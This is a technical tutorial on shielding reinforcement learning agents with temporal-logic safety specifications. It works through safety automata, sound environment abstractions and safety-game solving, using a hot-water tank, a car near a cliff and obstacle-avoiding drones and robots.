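# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with temporal-logic specifications

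## What a shield is and what it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A shield restricts or corrects the agent's actions so that a safety rule holds, both while the agent learns and after it goes into service. Before learning starts, engineers compute the shield from the rule, written in a formal language, and a simplified model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave the method its present form by bringing an idea from hardware verification into the learning loop.

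### The learning loop and its danger

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

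The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, including a starting state; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action; and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as an example. The states are cells on a map, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and a south-westerly wind makes the result of a move uncertain. Moving north from cell 4A takes the drone to cell 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind pushes it into a building in cell 5B.

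A learning agent starts without knowing these probabilities or the rewards. It learns them through exploration, taking actions whose results it does not yet know, and has to balance this against exploitation, taking the action that looks best so far. Exploration does little harm in a video game, where a crash only ends the round, but a real drone can be destroyed when it hits a building.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that it can, usually by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems are not ergodic because they would break before they had explored much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via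 Asking for Help* (2025) reviews such guarantees and describes two other approaches. Some theorems reset the agent periodically. Others compare the agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent has reached, so a past catastrophe no longer counts against it. Neither approach prevents irreversible damage, such as a vehicle crash.

Yet without some assumption of this kind, the problem has no solution. An untried action could be very good or disastrous, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for agents in very general environments, and argues that progress in AI will not remove the difficulty. It proposes a mentor who explores on the agent's behalf. The agent needs knowledge from outside, which a mentor supplies during learning and a shield's builders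 write down beforehand.

### Rules about sequences of events

Designers first write down the rule, precisely enough for an algorithm to work on. They usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are facts such as "crash" or "delivered" that are true or false at each step. It combines them using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four operators about time.

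| Operator | True at step i if | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Always, G φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬crash: the drone never crashes |
| Next, X φ | φ is true at step i + 1 | X landed: one step from now the drone is on the ground |
| Eventually, F φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F delivered: at some point the package arrives |
| Until, φ U ψ | ψ is true at step i or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from i up to that point | ¬release U at_target: the drone reaches the target and does not let go of the package before then |

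The operators can be nested. For example, G(low_battery → X descending) means that whenever the battery is low, the drone is descending one step later. Some authors write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties matters for a component that has to act during the run. If a run violates a safety property, such as G ¬crash, then some finite beginning of the run already violates it, whatever comes afterwards. No finite beginning can violate a liveness property, such as F delivered, because every beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A drone that has not yet delivered may still do so later.

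Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, as Könighofer and colleagues note, because any failure is observable at minute thirty. The "until" example in the table belongs to neither class. A drone that releases its package early violates it immediately, but a drone that hovers forever with its package also violates it, with no specific moment at which the violation occurs. In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan explain that a formula can safely be treated as a safety property if "not" appears only in front of atomic propositions and the only temporal operators are "next" and "always".

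Shields enforce safety properties because there is a last moment at which a shield can step in to prevent a violation. There is no such moment for F delivered, which requires that the package is eventually delivered. Könighofer and colleagues point out that any intervention might be premature, since the agent might have delivered the package by itself a little later.

### The safety automaton

To check a run against a safety formula, software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run one step at a time. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, an alphabet Σ of letters it can read, a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the letter just read, and a set F ⊆ Q of safe states (not the temporal operator F, "eventually"). In shielding, each letter pairs the agent's action with a label containing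 the environment facts relevant to the formula. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton stays in F throughout. Every LTL safety formula has such an automaton.

The automaton for G ¬crash needs only two states, "fine" and "crashed". It starts in "fine", its only safe state, and stays there as long as no label contains a crash. The first label with a crash moves it to "crashed", where it remains whatever labels follow. This matches the definition of a safety property, in which no later event can repair a violation.

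This rule applies to each step separately, so a list of forbidden cells could enforce it. Enforcing other rules requires memory. In one grid world from Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An automaton can count the steps with one state for being off the bomb, one for the first step on it, one for the second, and an unsafe state for the third. The robot may then stay on a bomb cell after one step but not after two, even though its position and action are the same in both cases.

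### What goes in and what comes out

On its own, the automaton detects violations only when it is too late to prevent them. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. Something has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, when it has not yet broken any rule. When to slow the car depends on how it moves, so a shield needs a model of the environment as well as a rule.

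This model can be much cruder than the MDP in which the agent learns. It needs no rewards, and for an absolute guarantee it needs no probabilities either, only a record of which events can follow which. It can also omit every feature that is irrelevant to the rule; for the drone, Könighofer and colleagues mention the temperature and the location of the goal. But it must allow every behaviour the real environment can show, which makes it a sound abstraction. An algorithm then treats the rule and model together as a game between the agent and a hostile environment, and keeps the actions after which the agent can still stay safe whatever the environment does.

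The resulting shield is a program that runs alongside the agent. At each step, it reads the current label and outputs either the list of safe actions for the agent to choose from or a replacement for an unsafe action the agent has already chosen. It enforces the rule with minimal interference, blocking an action only when allowing it could lead to a violation. The shield does not use the reward. In a self-driving car, for example, the rule can cover red lights and lanes, while the learner handles the passenger's preference for a quick or smooth ride.

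The obvious alternative is to leave the agent alone and subtract points for every violation. This needs no model, which is a large advantage, since a good model is often the hardest thing to come by. But an agent without prior knowledge learns about the penalty by incurring it, so violations during training are part of the method. Nor does the end of training bring certainty. A finite penalty is one term among many in the return, and a policy may come out ahead by risking it. Könighofer and colleagues make the point that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned carries no guarantee. (A related family of methods keeps a separate cost function beside the reward and constrains that.)

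Raising the penalty for unsafe actions does not replace a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues tested larger penalties in a 9-by-9 grid where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order while avoiding walls and bombs. The shielded agent and the unshielded agent with ordinary penalties both reached the top reward, but the unshielded agent with large penalties did not. Only the unshielded agents accumulated negative rewards. The comparison favours the shield because the grid is tiny and the shield had an exact model of it.

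### Where shields came from

The term "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed shields for circuits that are too complex to prove fully correct or that were bought from another company without the source code. A shield is a small component attached to the unchanged circuit that watches its inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any wrong output. Their example is the traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may coordinate with other lights and account for the time of day and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. An automaton with three safe states (highway green, farm road green, both red) is enough to express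 all three rules.

Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running software halted the program, or suppressed, inserted or delayed its actions. None of these methods would work for a traffic light, which has to show something at every moment. Bloem and colleagues also wanted the shield to hand control back quickly, so they allowed it to deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the design errs again within those steps, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer tries to keep the deviation small. This shield needs no model of traffic, because it controls the lamps and can always switch them to red. A shield that controls a car's brakes can't directly set where the car will be a second later, so it needs a model of how the car moves.

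*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) studies planning for a robot that must satisfy an LTL formula in an uncooperative environment while maximising a reward it does not know in advance. The method first computes a permissive strategy, which leaves the robot many choices at each step, all compatible with the formula. A learning algorithm then searches within that strategy for the best reward. In one test, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid had to avoid a second robot and earned a reward for standing diagonally next to it. The learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for positions zero to three steps away from the reward, exactly matching the theoretical optimum. Computing the strategy took 0.1 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid.

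Wen and colleagues also explain why safety rules suit this scheme so well. A safety formula always has a maximally permissive strategy, one that contains every strategy satisfying the formula, so the learner loses nothing by staying within it. A liveness formula may have no such strategy. Suppose an agent earns 10 at every step it spends in one state but must eventually visit another, where it earns nothing. Each further step of delay raises the return, but delaying forever breaks the rule, so no finite-memory strategy is optimal.

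Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Ehlers and Topcu, combined the two lines of work. They kept the learning setting of Wen and colleagues but took the idea of a separate component from the hardware work. They objected that the earlier method does not work with function approximation, that is, with neural networks in place of a table of values. A shield does not change the inside of the learner, and the computation it requires depends on the rule and the crude model, not on the size of the rest of the system. In one experiment, the learner was a neural network steering a simulated car around a block, and computing the shield took two seconds. The 2017 paper describes both kinds of shield, the one that lists safe actions and the one that corrects a chosen action. The shorter version, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, presents the correcting kind.

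### What the basic procedure assumes

The shielding procedure requires that the environment behaves like an MDP, that someone has built an abstraction of it, and that the learner can read both the shield's internal state and the environment's state. In full, the absolute guarantee depends on five conditions.

1. Nobody tolerates any risk. The computation ignores probabilities and treats every possible outcome as one the environment may choose. If the wind can blow the drone into a wall from every position, however rarely, then no action counts as safe and no shield exists.
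2. A sound model is available before learning starts. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield gives no protection against it.
3. The state is visible. At every step the shield receives the correct label, which a camera that mistakes a wall for open sky would not supply.
4. States and actions are finite in number, and time moves in steps. The position and speed of a real car vary continuously, so someone has to cut them into finitely many pieces without losing soundness.
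5. There is one agent. Everything else that moves belongs to the environment, and the computation assumes the worst of it. When Könighofer and colleagues put a second drone on the map, they modelled it as actively trying to collide with the first.

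## Writing the safety specification and the model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water storage tank to show how to write a rule and a model. An agent controls the inflow valve and must learn to use as little energy as possible. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn this by trial. The engineers do know the system's limits, including that the tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and none while it is shut. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case.

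### From a wish to a formula

The tank must never overflow or run dry. After the valve switches, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out. With one step per second, these requirements become an LTL formula that is a conjunction of four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry. |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows. |
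| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | If the valve is open now and shut one second later, it stays shut for the two seconds after that. |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | If the valve is shut now and open one second later, it stays open for the two seconds after that. |

When the valve is not switching, the left side of each implication is false, so the condition imposes no restriction. Each implication contains a "not", because "a implies b" means "not a, or b". Moving that "not" inward leaves it only in front of "open" and "close", so the formula passes Alechina and Logan's test for a safety property.

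Writing the formula exposes cases that the informal requirement didn't settle. For example, the four conditions apply only after a switch, so a valve that starts open may shut after one second. Engineers who want the three-second minimum to cover the initial setting too have to add a condition.

A forgotten hazard is harder to notice. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that plays *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers and has to avoid or destroy various objects. Their rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and not to surface without divers on board while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke this rule and scored as well as the unshielded one. But the rule didn't cover the objects, so the shield did nothing to stop the submarine from running into them. No algorithm can report such a gap, because a rule with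 fewer conditions is still valid and is easier to satisfy.

Sometimes the hazards are not yet known when engineers write the specification. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot in unknown territory whose sensors detect obstacles only at close range. They write many small rules of the form "always stay outside this region" and compute a shield for each one in advance. As the robot discovers obstacles, software combines the shields for the rules that now apply. Everything the robot cannot yet see counts as unsafe. The robots never collided in their experiments. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

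### From real states to labels

The safety automaton for the tank's formula needs a finite alphabet, but the water level is a real number. Engineers therefore choose a finite set of labels L and an observer function f: S → L, which assigns a label to each state of the real environment. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues use three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

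These labels do not match the formula exactly. An empty tank and a tank with half a litre get the same label, so the automaton cannot distinguish them and must count both as violations to be safe. The same happens near the top of the tank. In effect, the level must now stay between 1 and 99 litres, so the agent loses a litre of allowed range at each end. If the automaton counted both levels as safe instead, the tank could run dry undetected.

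### What makes a model sound

The model of the environment is also a safety automaton, and it reads the same letters as the automaton for the rule. Its set F contains the states in which nothing impossible has happened, whereas F in the automaton for the rule contains the states in which nothing forbidden has happened. For example, if the label changes from "below 1 litre" to "from 1 to 99 litres" while the valve stays shut, the model leaves F, because no water came in.

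Formally, an automaton is a sound abstraction of an MDP with observer function f if, for every sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the MDP can produce with actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the automaton's run never leaves F. The run starts in q₀ and continues with qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, (f(sᵢ), aᵢ)).

The model may also include behaviour that never occurs in the environment, so a finite, coarse model can stand in for an environment that has infinitely many states or that engineers know only roughly. They need to know only the limits of its behaviour. Rewards do not appear in the condition, so the unknown energy use of the heater does not matter here.

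The model also leaves out probabilities. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) models the same tank as a machine with 101 states, one for each whole number of litres from 0 to 100. At each step the agent opens or shuts the valve. The environment picks an inflow of 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and 0 if it is shut, and an outflow of 0 or 1 litre. The next level is the old level plus inflow minus outflow, cut off at 0 and 100. The paper gives the probabilities separately. With the valve open, for example, each of the four combinations of inflow and outflow has probability 1/4. Changing the probabilities would change the MDP, but the same machine would still be a sound model of it.

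The machine's whole-litre states also work for water that flows continuously if state 50 means "at least 50 and less than 51 litres". With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) and 2 litres (2 in, 0 out), so from anywhere in that band it ends up in band 50, 51 or 52. These are exactly the moves the machine allows. With the valve shut, the level falls by at most 1 litre and ends up in band 49 or 50.

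### How much detail to keep

The crudest sound model has a single state and accepts every sequence. It is useless because it allows a half-full tank to be empty a second later whatever the valve does. Useful models are more detailed than this but simpler than a full simulation, and engineers have to decide which variables to keep, how finely to divide their ranges, and how much freedom to give the environment.

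The model can omit a variable if it stays sound without it. People may draw more hot water in the morning than at night, but a model without a clock is sound as long as the outflow range of 0 to 1 litre covers every hour of the day. Such a model has to allow for the morning's outflow at night too, which may make the shield stricter than necessary then. The model does need the valve's recent history, because the three-second conditions depend on it, and the automaton for the rule already tracks it.

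Coarse states make the tank's shield stricter than necessary, and very coarse ones make a shield impossible. Suppose each state covers ten litres instead of one. A tank at the top of a band can reach the next band within a second, so the model has to allow this at every step, and three seconds of inflow can raise the modelled level by three bands. The shield must refuse to open the valve from 70 litres upwards, whereas one-litre bands allow it up to 93. With bands of 25 litres, three seconds with the valve shut can lower the modelled level from the fullest band to the one that includes empty. Shutting the valve is therefore never safe, but a valve that never shuts can make the tank overflow, so no shield exists even though the real tank is easy to control.

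Labels that hide a needed distinction cause the same failure. The three labels are enough to judge whether the tank has broken the rule, but a model that remembered only the current label could not distinguish 2 litres from 98. Opening the valve might then cause an overflow and shutting it might empty the tank, so neither action would count as safe. Waga and colleagues' machine avoids this by reading the inflow and outflow at every step, which lets it track the level.

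For systems with several continuous variables, such as a moving robot, Corsi and colleagues lay a uniform grid over the states and the control inputs. They describe the motion by a function x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u is the control input, and w is a disturbance from a bounded set. Here f is the dynamics, not the observer function. The grid model has to include every cell the system might reach from any point of the current cell under any disturbance in the set.

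The bounds have to come from outside the method. Some come from physics. For example, the width of a pipe limits the inflow. Others come from experts, such as a manufacturer who knows how much switching a valve can withstand. Data alone gives weaker support, since the largest outflow in a month of measurements may not be the largest possible. In the self-driving car experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the simulator sets the limits. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so a car facing a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets less than 25 pixels closer in that time. Their label marks any wall within 60 pixels, which leaves ample room to turn.

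### Rules that nobody can satisfy

Suppose the manufacturer asks for a full minute between switches instead of three seconds. An open valve can let in 120 litres in a minute, more than the tank holds, while a valve that stays shut forever may let the tank run dry. Each condition looks reasonable by itself, but no controller can guarantee all of them. Such a rule is unrealisable, and the algorithm returns no shield. It also returned no shield for a good rule when the model used 25-litre bands, so the engineers cannot tell from this result alone whether to change the rule or the model.

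Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that breaks the rule. In their main example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x. The environment wins in two steps by picking x = 1 and then x = 2, because the agent then needs a whole number above 1 and below 2. (If y could take fractions, 1.5 would always be a valid answer.)

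To find this sequence, software makes one copy of the rule φ for each time step and asks a solver whether the following formula is true:

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁)

In words, the question is whether some environment moves x₀ and x₁ make the rule fail whatever the agent does. The search starts with one step and adds more until it finds such moves, so its explanation is the shortest of this kind.

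These explanations are unconditional, meaning the environment's moves are fixed in advance. Often no such explanation exists, because the environment has to react to the agent. For example, the tank with the one-minute rule can overflow if nobody draws water while the valve is open, and it can run dry if people draw a full litre per second while the valve is shut. In a conditional explanation, the environment's moves depend on the agent's earlier moves. Every unrealisable safety rule has a conditional explanation of some length, but finding it can take far longer than finding an unconditional one. On industrial benchmarks, the faster version of the software searched 100 steps ahead for unconditional explanations in under 15 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching just 10 steps ahead for conditional ones took between six minutes and an hour and a half.

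Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate both kinds of explanation with a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent air. An unconditional explanation shows the wind pushing the drone into an obstacle however it steers. This is plausible because, in their simulation, steering moves the drone at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it 0.6. A conditional explanation shows the drone recovering from one gust and then being hit by a stronger one from the opposite side. This suggests a different repair, because the model lets the wind reverse from one step to the next, which they consider unrealistic. Engineers can limit the wind's strength in the model or how fast it turns, but either limit has to be true of the real wind. Otherwise, the repair produces a shield based on an unsound model.

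### Rules over numbers

Ordinary LTL cannot compare numbers, so someone has to define labels for ranges of numbers by hand, as with the tank. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues automate part of this work in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024). LTL modulo theories replaces LTL's atomic propositions with comparisons such as "x < 10". A theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers, determines which comparisons can be true together.

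In their example, the environment again picks x and the agent answers with y. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 in the next step. If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x in the same step. This rule is realisable, since y = 10 always works. Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four answers satisfy the rule, but the fifth must be above 9, because the previous x was 5, and at most 10, because x is now 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only value that meets both conditions.

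To compute the shield, software replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula recording which combinations are possible. It then groups the infinitely many values of x into finitely many classes, according to which combinations the agent can choose. The three classes here are 10 or more, exactly 9, and less than 9. Exactly 9 is separate because no whole number is both above 9 and at most 9. The result is an ordinary LTL formula that is realisable exactly when the original is.

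The choice of classes also affects how often the shield interferes. A hostile environment would never pick a number below 9, because 9 leaves the agent fewer options, so the software can drop the class "less than 9" to save time. The shield remains correct, but it treats x = 0 as if it were 9, so it can override the agent's answer y = 2 even though that answer breaks no rule.

With this method, someone still has to write a model of how the water in the tank rises and falls. The method's comparisons relate numbers within a single step, but the tank's next level depends on its current one. In their work on explanations, Rodríguez and colleagues leave for future research logics that carry richer data between steps.

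## Computing the shield by solving a safety game

The rule and the model of the environment are now both safety automata that read the same letters. Alshiekh and colleagues use software to combine them into a game between the agent and the environment. The software then finds the winning region, which is the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield is the list of actions that keep the game inside this region.

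### Combining the rule and the model

Suppose the rule's automaton has states Q, transition function δ and safe states F, and the model's automaton has Q′, δ′ and F′. A state of the game is a pair with one state from each automaton. Both automata read every letter at the same time, so a label l and an action a move the game as follows:

Δ((q, q′), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ′(q′, (l, a)))

Each pair in the tank's game combines the valve's recent history with the water level, because the shield needs both to account for what can happen next. If the valve opened a second ago, it has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level determines whether the tank has room for the water that could flow in during that time, up to four litres.

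In each round, the environment picks a label and the agent answers with an action. The label describes the current state, so the agent learns the result of its action only from the next label. The agent wins if the game never leaves this set of safe states:

W₀ = (F × Q′) ∪ (Q × (Q′ \ F′))

The first part contains the states in which the agent has kept the rule, and the second contains those in which the environment has left the model. The states in the second part have to count as safe because the environment may pick any label, including impossible ones. Otherwise it could win every game with an impossible label, for example by emptying a full tank in one second, and no shield would exist. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. If the real environment leaves the model, the shield treats every action as safe from then on.

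### Removing the losing states

Some states in W₀ are safe now but already lost, because the environment can force a violation later. Software removes them in rounds. It uses an operator called Force, which takes a set of states X and returns the states from which the agent can make sure that the next state is in X:

Force(X) = {g : for every label l there is an action a with Δ(g, l, a) ∈ X}

Each round keeps only the states from which the agent can stay in the current set for one more step:

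Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ Force(Wᵢ)

The rounds stop when a round removes no states. This must happen eventually because the game has finitely many states and no round adds any. The remaining set is the winning region W. If the start state is not in W, the rule is unrealisable for this model. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) presents this loop as the standard textbook solution.

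*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gets the same result by starting from the bad states instead and repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force the game into the set found so far. After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a violation within i steps.

For every state left in W and every label, the agent has at least one action that leads to another state in W, so it can continue forever. The shield allows exactly these actions:

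allowed(g, l) = {a : Δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

While the agent runs, the shield only has to keep track of the current game state and look up the allowed actions.

### A car and a cliff

A small version of the cliff example illustrates the rounds. A car is d cells from the edge and has a speed v from 0 to 3. At each step, the agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. Braking at speed 0 and accelerating at speed 3 have no effect. The car then moves v cells, where v is the new speed, or v + 1 cells if it slips, but a car at speed 0 stays where it is. The car crashes if d falls to 0 or less.

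The rule G ¬crash needs no memory, so the pair (d, v) describes the whole state of the game. The game is easiest to set up if the agent acts first and the environment then decides whether the road slips, the order Alechina and Logan use. Each round keeps a state if at least one action leads only to states that are still kept, with or without a slip. Braking always gives the lowest speed and the shortest move, so if braking fails, every other action fails too.

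In the first round, a car at speed 2 brakes to 1 and may move 2 cells, so it is lost if d is 2 or less. A car at speed 3 brakes to 2 and may move 3 cells, so it is lost if d is 3 or less. A car at speed 1 can stop immediately and is safe at any d above 0.

In the second round, speed 3 and d = 5 is also lost, because braking may take the car to speed 2 and d = 2, which the first round showed to be lost. At speed 3 and d = 6, the worst result of braking is speed 2 and d = 3, from which the car can still stop. The third round changes nothing, so the computation ends.

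| Losing states | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 |
| After round 1 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 2 | d ≤ 3 |
| After round 2 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 2 | d ≤ 5 |
| After round 3 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 2 | d ≤ 5 |

The shield allows an action if its worst result is in the winning region. At speed 2, accelerating raises the speed to 3 and may move the car 4 cells. The car is safe at speed 3 only if d is at least 6, so the shield allows accelerating at speed 2 only if d is at least 10. The same calculation for the other actions shows that whether an action is allowed at a given distance depends only on the new speed.

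| Speed after the action | Longest move | Allowed if d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cells | 1 |
| 1 | 2 cells | 3 |
| 2 | 3 cells | 6 |
| 3 | 4 cells | 10 |

Suppose the car accelerates from speed 2 at d = 10, and the road slips at every step. The car moves to d = 6, then brakes to d = 3 and d = 1, where it stops one cell from the edge. From d = 9, the same slips would take it to 5, then 2, then over the edge. The shield blocks accelerating at d = 9, even though a single step without a slip would save the car, because the environment may choose a slip every time.

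A check that looks only one step ahead would allow accelerating from d = 5, since the car moves at most 4 cells. But the car would then be at d = 1 or 2 with speed 3, where braking moves it at least 2 cells, so it would crash even on a dry road.

### The tank's thresholds

For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtain a game with 602 states. One error state covers every violation of the rule, and one "paradise" state covers every case in which the environment has deviated from the model. The other 600 states each combine a valve history with a water level, and most of them are winning. The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. When the level becomes too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches at least 4 litres.

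Both numbers follow from the three-second condition. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the inflow can be as high as 2 litres per second and the outflow can be zero. From 93 litres, the level can rise to 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, the highest allowed level, but from 94 it can rise to 100. Once shut, the valve must stay shut for three seconds, during which up to 1 litre per second can flow out. From 4 litres, the level can fall to 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, the lowest allowed level, but from 3 it can fall to 0.

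The rounds produce these numbers without this calculation. With levels in whole litres, the first round removes the states in which the valve opened one or two seconds ago and the level is 98 or 99, because the valve must stay open for at least one more second. The second round removes levels 96 and 97 for a valve that opened one second ago, because the next second could lead to a state already removed. If the valve opens at 94, the level could reach 96 a second later, so opening is allowed only up to 93. At the bottom of the tank, the same two rounds remove level 1 for a valve that shut one or two seconds ago, and level 2 for one that shut one second ago. There are nine losing states in all.

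The thresholds also leave the learner free over a wide range of levels. After three seconds at one setting, a shut valve may stay shut as long as the level is at least 2 litres, and an open valve may stay open up to 97 litres. From 4 to 93 litres, a valve that has kept its setting for three seconds may stay as it is or switch, and the agent can look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

### What the computation costs

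The number of states in the game is the number in the rule's automaton times the number in the model. The rounds as described recheck every state each time, but keeping a count of each state's remaining actions avoids this. When the software finds a losing state, it follows the incoming transitions backward and crosses out the corresponding actions. A state whose count reaches zero is also losing. Each transition needs only one visit, so a game with m transitions takes O(m) time, as *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) explains.

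The size of the game is the harder problem. Alechina and Logan point out that the rule's automaton can be double exponential in the length of the formula, and 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion at n = 5. Many practical rules need much smaller automata. The tank's automaton, for example, has to track little more than whether the valve is open or shut and whether it has been that way for one, two or at least three seconds.

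Each added variable multiplies the number of states in the model. The car has 120 safe states if the model covers distances up to 30 cells. Adding ten positions across the road and eight directions of travel raises this to 9,600. In the robot experiments of Corsi and colleagues, computing the shields took one minute on the coarsest grid and nearly nine and a half minutes on the finest, which had about four times as many cells.

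Symbolic methods describe whole sets of states with formulas instead of listing the states one by one. Bloem, Egly and colleagues give the example of the even numbers from 0 to 65,535. A list would have 32,768 entries, but if 16 true-or-false variables represent a number's binary digits, the short formula "the last digit is 0" describes the whole set. Most tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a type of graph that works well for many sets but becomes enormous for others. Bloem and colleagues' tool uses solvers for logical formulas instead. It was about ten times faster than a simple BDD-based tool and competitive with a highly optimised one. In the worst case, all these methods still take time exponential in the size of the symbolic description.

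When the full game is too large, a shield can examine only the states the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps, but its guarantee then ends at that horizon, as Corsi and colleagues note. For the car, looking two steps ahead would allow accelerating at speed 2 from d = 8, which is still too close. Looking three steps ahead gives the correct minimum distance, 10, because the car can accelerate and then brake almost to a stop within three steps. In larger problems, nobody knows the necessary horizon without solving the game.

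*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a Python library that computes a shield once before training and connects it to standard learning software, so engineers no longer have to write the solver themselves. The user supplies a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of this model. For worst-case guarantees, the user replaces random events with choices by an opponent. Pranger and Könighofer regard writing the model as the main remaining obstacle.

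### When the rule changes during a run

A shield protects the agent only under the rule for which it was computed. Suppose the car is at d = 5 with speed 2, which is a winning state, when a barrier appears three cells before the cliff. The car is now 2 cells from the barrier, and at speed 2 this is a losing state. Even a new shield computed instantly could not guarantee that the car avoids the barrier. Changing the rule therefore requires computing the new shield quickly and making sure that the agent is still in a state from which that shield can work.

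Corsi and colleagues address both by precomputing small shields, which software combines as the robot discovers obstacles. Their coarsest grid divides the visible square around the robot into 400 cells. Preparing a shield for every combination of occupied cells would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations, but preparing one per cell takes only 400. The software allows an action only if the shields for all the occupied cells allow it.

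Combining shields can leave a state with no allowed action. Suppose a robot that cannot stop or reverse drives down a corridor that forks, with an obstacle in each branch. The shield for the left obstacle allows only the right branch, and the shield for the right obstacle allows only the left. Each shield is correct, but together they forbid every action at the fork. The software therefore runs the removal rounds again and treats states without an allowed action as losing. The combined shield then keeps the robot out of the corridor.

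The second computation is faster than starting from scratch because the small shields have already ruled out many transitions. It also gives the same result, because any action that a small shield blocks could lead to a violation of the combined rule.

The takeover relies on each shield treating unseen space as unsafe, which keeps the robot inside the visible square. If a newly discovered obstacle puts the robot outside the new shield's winning region, the old shield stays in force until a later one can take over. The old shield remains valid because it only lets the robot move through space the robot has already seen. This argument requires that the obstacles don't move and that a shield exists at the start.

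Preparation took about three minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. During the run, the method's advantage over recomputing the shield was largest on the finest grid. The robot sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields that this method does not solve. Updates that take seconds are also still slow, because each step in the robot's model lasts a tenth of a second. A real robot would have to rely on the old shield until each update finished.

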